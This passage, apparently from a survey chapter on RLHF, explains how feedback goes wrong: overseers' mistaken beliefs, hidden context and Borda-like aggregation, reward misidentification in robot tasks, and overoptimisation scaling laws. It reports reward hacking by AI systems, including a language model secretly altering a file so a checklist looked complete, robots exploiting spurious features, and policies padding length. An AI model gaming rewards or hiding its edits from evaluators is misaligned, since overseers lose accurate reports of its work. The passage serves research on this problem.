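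*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists later examples. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the policy had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the policy learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model changed a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete.

Their remedy is to work out what the judge believed had happened, and to credit the feedback to that. They assume that people value behaviour by its features. Let $R_k$ be the worth of feature $k$, $\lambda_k(\tau)$ the amount of it actually present in the behaviour $\tau$, and $b_k(o)$ the amount that the judge believes is present after seeing the observation $o$. The true value $G$ and the judge's feedback $G_J$ are then

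$$G(\tau) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\tau)\, R_k, \qquad G_J(o) = \sum_k b_k(o)\, R_k$$

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 1 and having the hand in front of it is worth 0. In the false grasp, the hand is only in front of the ball, so the true value is 0, but the judge believes the hand is grasping the ball and gives feedback of 1. Ordinary RLHF attributes that 1 to the hand's position. Someone who knew what the judge believed would attribute it to grasping, and the policy would then be rewarded for grasping the ball.

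Even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs can leave the values ambiguous. Suppose that after every clip the judge believes either that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball, or that it did neither. The feedback then reveals only the combined worth of grasping and lifting, not the worth of a grasp without a lift. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all the observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur in the environment.

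An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), treated a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened, and showed in small theoretical examples that modelling such beliefs helps a system learn from the feedback. Lang and Forré switched to features because they think it unrealistic that people form such distributions over whole sequences of events. But their method needs a list of the judge's features, which they admit nobody has. They prove that a broader belief model can replace the exact one if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it in an experiment. The theory also assumes that the judge can report $G_J$ as an exact number,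 which people find hard to do.

### One person with more than one standard

Even a judge who sees everything may not have one fixed set of preferences. Casper and colleagues note that people's preferences depend on context and change over time, and that the examples used to train the reward model often don't record that context. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information "hidden context", which covers anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week, the judge's reading of the instructions, or the judge's identity. A VLM given a vague task description must similarly fill in missing information.

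Suppose someone wants short answers on working days and long ones at weekends, and the reward model doesn't receive the date. Short answers win five-sevenths of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores them $\ln(5/2)$, or about 0.92, higher on every day of the week and treats the predictable weekend preference for long ones as noise.

With more options, the fitted model can fail to capture any of the person's preferences. A person might have three equally common moods, ranking three answers A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Then A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The fitted model gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each answer in a pair will win half the time.

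Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what happens in general. If the training pairs are a uniform random sample, the reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. The count can also be interpreted as an average percentile. In effect, the fit replaces an option's value in each hidden context with its percentile among all the options, then averages the percentiles. The best option in a context gets the top percentile whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest, so strong preferences lose much of their weight, which explains the failure with A and B.

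### One reward function for everybody

When several people supply the labels, the hidden context is who they are, and fitting the reward model amounts to an implicit vote among them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. In this example, 80 per cent of users have high incomes and find the information a nuisance, worth −1 point to them, while it is worth 10 points to the others. The average value is 1.2 points per user. But the information loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores other content higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and the policy learns to leave the grant out.

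Casper and colleagues' description of this kind of outcome as the majority winning is true for two options, but with three or more, even the majority may lose. Suppose 51 judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 51 to 49, while B beats C unanimously.

| Answer | Average share of votes against the other two | Fitted score, with C set to 0 |
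|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 0.80 |
| B | 74.5% | 1.51 |
| C | 24.5% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B above A and predicts that B will beat A about 67 per cent of the time, but B wins 49 per cent of the time. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option among the known faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

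The reassurance from the Boltzmann theorem does not extend to this case. For demonstrations, it was enough that people took the best action most often. Here, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when a majority favours the better option in every pair. If the 51 judges value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 49 value them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages also put A first, B second and C last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

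The outcome also depends on which answers are in the pool. If C drops out, A wins by 51 to 49. In an election the list of candidates is fixed, but in RLHF the candidates are answers generated by the policy, which keeps changing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig for this mismatch between voting theory and training.

Labellers may even have a reason to lie. If the 51 labellers who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, A ranks first with an average of 51 per cent, ahead of C at 50 per cent and B at 49 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive could make RLHF systems vulnerable once people know how their feedback is counted.

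### What a distributional reward model can recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution shows that an unobserved factor is affecting the judgements. The width reflects that factor rather than a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as more labels arrive.

They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Half of the labels mark which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half mark which was less harmful, but the reward model isn't given the standard behind each label. The answers themselves explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on each half separately, but only 53 per cent when it was trained on both together, so the method had detected the mixture.

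They then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt they had a safe answer and a harmful one, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often its scores matched people's judgments about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
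|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring uses the bottom 1 per cent point of the spread rather than the average, so an answer must look acceptable under both standards. The improvement comes entirely from this step, because the distributional model did worse than the standard one without it. For another version of the method, which describes each spread by a mean and a variance, the figure fell from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent. These results come from scoring prepared pairs of answers, not from a policy trained on the scores, so they don't show how a chatbot would behave.

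Caution works here because an answer that divides the labels is often dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, an option divides people because a minority badly needs it, and cautious scoring could rank it even lower. The method also can't recover the lost averages. It can represent B as sometimes better than A and sometimes worse, but the labels still don't show whether B's good cases are worth 2 or 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine the divisive cases themselves, which may be a more useful application of the method.

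Recording the context, where possible, is a more direct remedy. A reward model that is given the user's income can learn that low-income students want the grant information and others don't, and the chatbot can treat them differently. But this doesn't help with an influence that nobody thought to record, and it helps little when the judge overlooked something.

In 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* still described widely used RLHF objectives as Borda-like. It added that every method of learning from preferences implies some rule for combining those preferences, including methods that train the policy on comparisons without a reward model.

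## Misgeneralisation: when correct labels teach the wrong reward

Correct labels constrain a reward model's scores only on the kinds of behaviour the judge compared. On other kinds, the scores depend on how the model generalises.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

More data is the obvious remedy, so it helps to know what an unlimited supply would achieve. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for several kinds of feedback. A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions would have produced exactly the same data. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ produces, and $g(R)$ for what the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

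$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, any two reward functions that produce the same data must also lead to the same policy.

Comparisons do well by this standard if the judge's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge compares every possible fragment of behaviour with every other many times, the data determine the reward for everything that can happen. If the judge compares only complete runs, the data leave two things undetermined. One is the shaping bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ from the previous section, which doesn't change the best policy. The other is the reward for events that can never occur in that environment, which makes no difference there. If the judge never makes mistakes, the comparisons leave more ambiguity, as with actions A and B.

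The ambiguity that Casper and colleagues stress therefore does not change which policy is best, as long as the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and the environment never changes.

Comparisons can leave part of the reward undetermined, and this can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose drawer handles never break in a simulator. Comparisons from the simulator won't determine the reward for breaking one, however many are collected, but a real robot arm can break a handle. Skalse and colleagues note that when the new environment allows very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on the biases of the learning algorithm.

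Demonstrations are even less reliable. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y half the time, and the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y has the same average, so a person pursuing it would act the same way, and a system watching that person could not rule it out. If X happens 60 per cent of the time in a new environment, the action's average reward under the wrong function is 21, but its true reward is still 1. Comparisons avoid this problem because the judge sees which outcome occurred.

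All these results assume that the judge has compared every possible run many times. Skalse and colleagues leave limited data to future work. In practice, the judge sees only a small and rather uniform sample of behaviour, in which the features that matter often occur together with irrelevant ones.

### Two features that always occur together

Imagine a reward model that scores an image on two features, success $s$ and brightness $b$, each with its own weight:

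$$r = w_s s + w_b b$$

In every training pair the preferred image has $s = 1$ and $b = 1$, and the other has $s = 0$ and $b = 0$. Perhaps all the successful attempts took place in the afternoon. The judge cares only about success, and every label is correct. The loss on each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(w_s(1-0) + w_b(1-0)\big) = -\log \sigma(w_s + w_b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the sum of the weights appears. A model that looks only at success ($w_s = 2$, $w_b = 0$) has a loss of 0.13, and so does a model that looks only at brightness ($w_s = 0$, $w_b = 2$). A million more pairs of the same kind would not separate them.

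The choice between the two has to depend on something other than the labels. Developers often add L2 regularisation, a penalty of $\lambda(w_s^2 + w_b^2)$ that discourages large weights. For a given sum, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. For example, it is $2\lambda$ for weights of 1 and 1, but $4\lambda$ for weights of 2 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.06$, both weights are about 1 in the best fit.

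A success at brightness 1 scores 2 and a failure at brightness 3 scores 3, so the model predicts that the judge would prefer the failure 73 per cent of the time. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because with any two equal positive weights $w$, the failure scores $3w$ and the success scores $2w$. If the developer tested the model on fresh pairs collected in the same way, the model would get every pair right.

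The range of the features matters as much as their weights. Brightness can exceed 1, the maximum value for success, so a policy that can turn up a lamp can always outscore one that only completes the task.

The remedy is to include pairs in which the features disagree, such as a dark success ($s = 1$, $b = 0$) that the judge prefers to a bright failure ($s = 0$, $b = 1$). The loss on such a pair depends on $w_s - w_b$, so training on it raises $w_s$ relative to $w_b$. If half of the pairs are like this, the best fit sets $w_b$ to 0. With $\lambda = 0.06$, the ordinary success gets a higher reward than the failure at brightness 3 once these pairs make up about 11 per cent of the data. But the data will include such pairs only if somebody suspects that the reward model relies on brightness, or if the policy produces a bright failure and the judge sees it.

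### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause of the judge's preference. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it occurs during reward learning. Policies can make a similar mistake on their own. In the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, they could confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

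Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe their paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, as the first systematic study of the problem in reward models. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding) and scratching an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). To get runs of varying quality, they took an expert policy for each task and made it act at random some of the time. They then used the simulator's true reward to label which run in each pair was better. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 pairs, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate runs, and trained a new policy on its scores for a million steps. They averaged the results over three repeats.

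| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate of policy trained on learned reward | Success rate of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these failures, because the reward models scored the failed policies above the successful ones. On Reacher, the reward model gave an average score of 45.0 to the policy trained on the learned reward and 3.4 to the one trained on the true reward.

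The Feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the person's head. In almost all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position along its line of approach, with the mouth at 0 and positive values in front of it. A reward that falls with distance from the mouth, $-|x|$, and one that falls with position, $-x$, are identical when $x$ is positive. At $x = -0.3$, behind the mouth, the distance reward is −0.3 and the position reward is +0.3. The reward model had learned something close to the position reward, which keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth.

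On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. States with high reward in the training data had slightly higher joint speeds than the rest, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the training data. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a folded arm that was also spinning above both.

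The training data were probably less varied than the number of labels makes them look. Just 324 runs can form 52,326 different pairs, and all the runs came from corrupted versions of one expert.

Among several remedies, Tien and colleagues tried removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This greatly improved the Reacher policy but didn't help on Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. Removing too much can also turn misgeneralisation into misspecification. When the reward model on Feeding could not observe the food, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and the success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

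Larger reward models didn't reliably produce better policies. The Itch Scratching task remained unsolved even with more data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and perfect labels. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The existing inputs already contained enough information to infer this, but simpler features fitted the labels nearly as well. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, so the result on size is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

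### Reward models that could not train a second policy

A policy can behave well even when its reward model is badly wrong about other behaviour, because the two were trained together. Each version of the reward model only has to guide the policy from its current behaviour. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) tested reward models more strictly by freezing the finished model and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

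The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its speed minus a penalty for effort. The simulator generated labels with exactly the kind of noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which made some of them wrong. The reward model also received every input on which the true reward depended, so its form was right.

Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each to train five new policies. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse.

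The likely reason is a difference in the clips that the original policies supplied. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from poor running to good. With 8 million, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. A new policy starts out moving at random, so it needs accurate scores for bad behaviour, but the reward model had been trained on few labels for such behaviour. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not find the same effect in a simple 10-by-10 grid.

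In this experiment, the off-distribution behaviour was ordinary incompetence that the original policy no longer showed, rather than the new and clever behaviour people usually imagine.

Another experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided in half by a wall with a two-cell gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inner half. The original policies seldom left it, so the outer half had few labels, and the reward networks wrongly gave some of its cells very high scores. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing because the false rewards drew them into the outer half.

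The researchers then averaged the scores of five networks, each fitted to a different resample of the data. Every new policy now did at least as well as its original. Averaging helps because five networks seldom make the same random error in the same cell. If their errors are independent and have a spread of $\sigma_e$, the average has a spread of

$$\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45\,\sigma_e$$

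so extreme false rewards become much rarer. It doesn't remove errors that all five networks share. In the brightness example, every member of an ensemble would divide the weight equally between success and brightness, and their average would still prefer the bright failure. The members would also agree with one another, so a developer who used disagreement as a warning sign would see none.

McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who needs only one policy in one environment could keep the original policy and discard the reward model, but they argue that such a method hasn't really learned a reward function. This objection matters in practice when developers reuse a reward model with a different policy or a stronger training algorithm, which is common with language models.

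### Tone and length

For language models, the features most like brightness are stylistic. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "target" features, which the developer wants the reward model to value, from "spoiler" features, which the model learns to value by accident. The researchers studied an open-source reward model trained on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers. A version of GPT-4 marked each answer for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward model's score when the others stayed the same.

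Training on the dataset moved the reward model in the right direction. Before training, the model scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal, and afterwards it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher. It still gave eloquence a bonus of 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

Even after training on the dataset, the reward model scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26 per cent of pairs. In 8 per cent of all pairs, it agreed with the human label before training and disagreed afterwards. These figures overstate misgeneralisation, since some of the labels are doubtful. GPT-4 found no difference between the two answers on the target features in 73 per cent of pairs. Where the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 34 per cent of the time, compared with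 86 per cent where the reward model had agreed both times. The two models might share a bias, but the human label may also have been wrong, or the labeller may have applied a different standard.

Revel and colleagues got cleaner evidence by having another language model change the style of 1 per cent of the pairs while keeping their meaning, so the correct labels should have stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Of the features they checked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13 per cent when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12 per cent when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, but a policy can easily change its tone.

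Length is easier to exploit, because a policy can keep adding words. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA language models, compares training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes. The policy raised its scores largely by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length stayed much more stable when the reward model had 72 billion.

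Researchers measured the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers, with and without a correction for style. Adding another training technique to a run with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the uncorrected score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so the apparent improvement came from style.

The team also added pairs to the reward model's training data as a defence, similar to the dark success and the bright failure. In these pairs, a stronger language model gave the worse answer and a weaker one gave the better. The team gave the stronger model a slightly altered question, so that its answer was well written but off topic for the original. These pairs separate polish from quality, which go together in most data. Asking the stronger model to make subtle errors didn't work.

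### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally test a reward model on pairs that they kept out of the training data. Let $D$ be the distribution of pairs from which the training data came, $D_\pi$ the distribution of pairs that the optimised policy produces, and $E$ the share of pairs that the reward model orders incorrectly. In these symbols, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = E(D_\pi) - E(D)$$

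A held-out test estimates $E(D)$, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. It can show that a network has memorised its training examples, but it can't measure the gap between $E(D)$ and $E(D_\pi)$. In the brightness example, $E(D)$ is 0. If the policy produces failures at brightness 3 and ordinary successes, then $E(D_\pi)$ is 1 on pairs of one success and one failure, and the gap is 1, the largest possible value.

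Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that low training error doesn't guarantee low regret. For example, suppose a policy can choose among 1,000 behaviours with true rewards ranging from 0 to 1, and each appears equally often in the training data. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives 1.1 to one whose true reward is 0. Its average error is only 0.0011, but a fully optimised policy will choose the overrated behaviour every time, so its regret is 1, the highest possible. With a million behaviours and still only one wrong score, the average error would be a thousand times smaller and the regret would be the same.

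The same example shows what would give a guarantee. Let $b$ be the best behaviour, $c$ the one that the policy chooses, $\epsilon$ the average error on the training distribution, and $p$ the smallest probability that this distribution gives to any behaviour. Since the policy chose $c$, its learned score is at least as high as that of $b$, and therefore

$$R(b) - R(c) \;\le\; |R(b) - r_\phi(b)| + |r_\phi(c) - R(c)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{p}$$

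With 1,000 equally common behaviours, the average error would have to be below 0.0001 to keep the regret below 0.1, which may be achievable. But a language model can write so many different answers that $p$ is practically zero, and the bound then no longer usefully limits the regret. Coverage of the possible behaviours therefore matters more than the number of labels.

Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in the robot experiments, where reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy sometimes led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy that were trained on less data. They also fitted some reward models to labels with simulated human errors and measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. The models fitted to noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those fitted to clean labels on the training distribution, but further from it on the states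 that the policies later visited.

Looking inside the reward model can reveal a fault that its accuracy doesn't show. On Reacher, a map of how each input affected the score showed that the model was rewarding speed. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which explored such techniques, warns that they aren't guaranteed to find a problem and could give engineers a false sense of security. The techniques also tend to work best when someone already knows which inputs should matter, and that is easier to know for a robot arm than for an essay.

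### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Public benchmarks for reward models are a larger version of the held-out test. RewardBench, which appeared in 2024, checks whether a reward model gives the better of two prepared answers the higher score. The Nemotron-Cascade team used it to choose their reward model, and then compared the benchmark results with the policies that came out of training. All four of these reward models started from the same family of language models, Qwen2.5:

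| Size of reward model (parameters) | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The smallest and largest models differ by about 3 points, so it would be hard to predict from their scores that one would encourage long answers and the other wouldn't. The largest also produced the best policy on Arena-Hard after the correction for style, and about 3 per cent higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1 per cent.

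Wang, Lee and colleagues found that a low RewardBench score usually predicted a poor policy, but the highest score didn't necessarily predict the best one. They suspect that above 90 the benchmark is close to saturated, so further gains are weak evidence of usefulness and a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more. Policy training also adds randomness. On this evidence, a benchmark is better for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among good ones. The evidence comes from one team and mostly one family of models, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

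The team also found that when they trained the policy on kinds of prompt that the reward model had not seen, the scores became misleading, and training often became unstable or collapsed. They therefore drew the policy's prompts from the reward model's own dataset. They left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs could check the answers more reliably. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts had reduced performance on AIME 2025 by 2 per cent.

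Larger reward models handled unfamiliar outputs better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable for 350 steps, which the team extended to 950 by adding several techniques, including a KL penalty and a limit on extreme rewards. The 72-billion-parameter model needed none of these for stable training. This result is more hopeful than the one from the small robot networks, where extra capacity didn't reliably help. A large pretrained model already represents many features of a text besides its length, so it has better features to use when the labels are consistent with more than one.

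An unfamiliar input can even receive a useful score by luck. When some answers reached the length limit before the policy had finished reasoning, the developers passed the whole unfinished text to the reward model, which usually gave it a low score although the training data had contained nothing like it. These low scores discouraged rambling, as the developers wanted, but the reward model's labels had not trained it to give them, and a different network might have scored the same texts highly.

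Keeping to familiar prompts also controls only part of the reward model's input, because the model scores each prompt together with an answer written by the policy. Casper and colleagues point out that without labels in the regions the policy is exploring, it is hard to detect when the reward model's scores have become meaningless. New labels would measure the gap between those scores and human judgements only until the next round of training changed the policy's answers.

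## How policy training exploits the errors

Before policy training, a reward model may give wrong scores to both good and bad answers. Training then favours the highest-scoring answers, which include both good answers and overrated ones.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true rewards follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Over all answers, the errors average zero. Over the winning answers, they don't:

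| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of each winning score is error, because true reward and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both parts are independent, normal and average zero, the expected true reward $R$ of an answer with score $s$ is

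$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the score would be real.

In this example the true reward keeps rising with $n$, though more slowly than the scores. It would fall only if the errors got worse in the region that selection favours. In an example from Gao and colleagues, selection keeps favouring longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

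Reinforcement learning can push further, because it changes the policy that produces the next batch of answers. If training fully solves the KL-penalised objective, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and all other answers score the same. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the trick's probability by $e^5$, or about 148, before rescaling, so the trick appears in 13 per cent of answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, it appears in 96 per cent. A test on 100 answers from the starting policy would probably have missed the trick.

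### The gold-model experiments

Measuring the fall in true reward takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. Their "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, defined the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimised policies against these proxies. They could then check the gold score of any answer without collecting more human judgements.

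Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. Each curve starts at zero, the starting policy's score. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still predicted the scores well.

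Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ in the best-of-n curve. The slope is $1 - 0.6d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = 1.67$ with a value of 0.83. The KL divergence there is $d^2$, about 2.8 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 2.8 nats at about $n = 43$. At twice the distance, $d = 3.33$, the true reward is back to zero. The divergence is then four times as large, about 11.1 nats, and $n$ is about 180,000. A developer who looked only at the proxy would see no reason to stop at 43.

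The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Gao and colleagues warn that the curve's formula probably fails near the origin, where it implies an infinite slope. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy to get the same improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

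Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$. Halving $b$ to 0.15 in the example doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs, so 180,000 samples, which gave no gain before, would become the optimal number. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, whereas training a reward model on the same labels four times made no difference.

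A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes of 2022 models. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop fitting for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

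In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the widely used KL penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy. At any given distance from that policy, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping early. The paper notes that this result may depend on its training settings.

The design leaves out the gold model's mistakes, since its scores count as the true reward. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models tend to be correlated with one another, so results with a model as the judge may not carry over to human judges.

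Similar curves appear without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so these results give little support for the logarithm.

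### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the improvement from $M$ comparisons within a KL limit of $K$ is at most

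$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ limits how selective the policy can be. The part with $M$ limits how many answers the labels say anything about, because an answer that nobody compared is no better than average as far as the policy can know. They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit.

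The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so doubling the labels justifies raising it by only about 0.7 nats. Developers risk over-optimisation if they raise it by more than this, but a smaller increase wastes some of the labels.

Experiments tested the part of the rule about labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40 per cent over that range. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the data barely distinguish the two, though they rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The experiments used labels from the gold model and selected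 or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the rule holds for human labels or for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

A developer might hope to avoid these limits with a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

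$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

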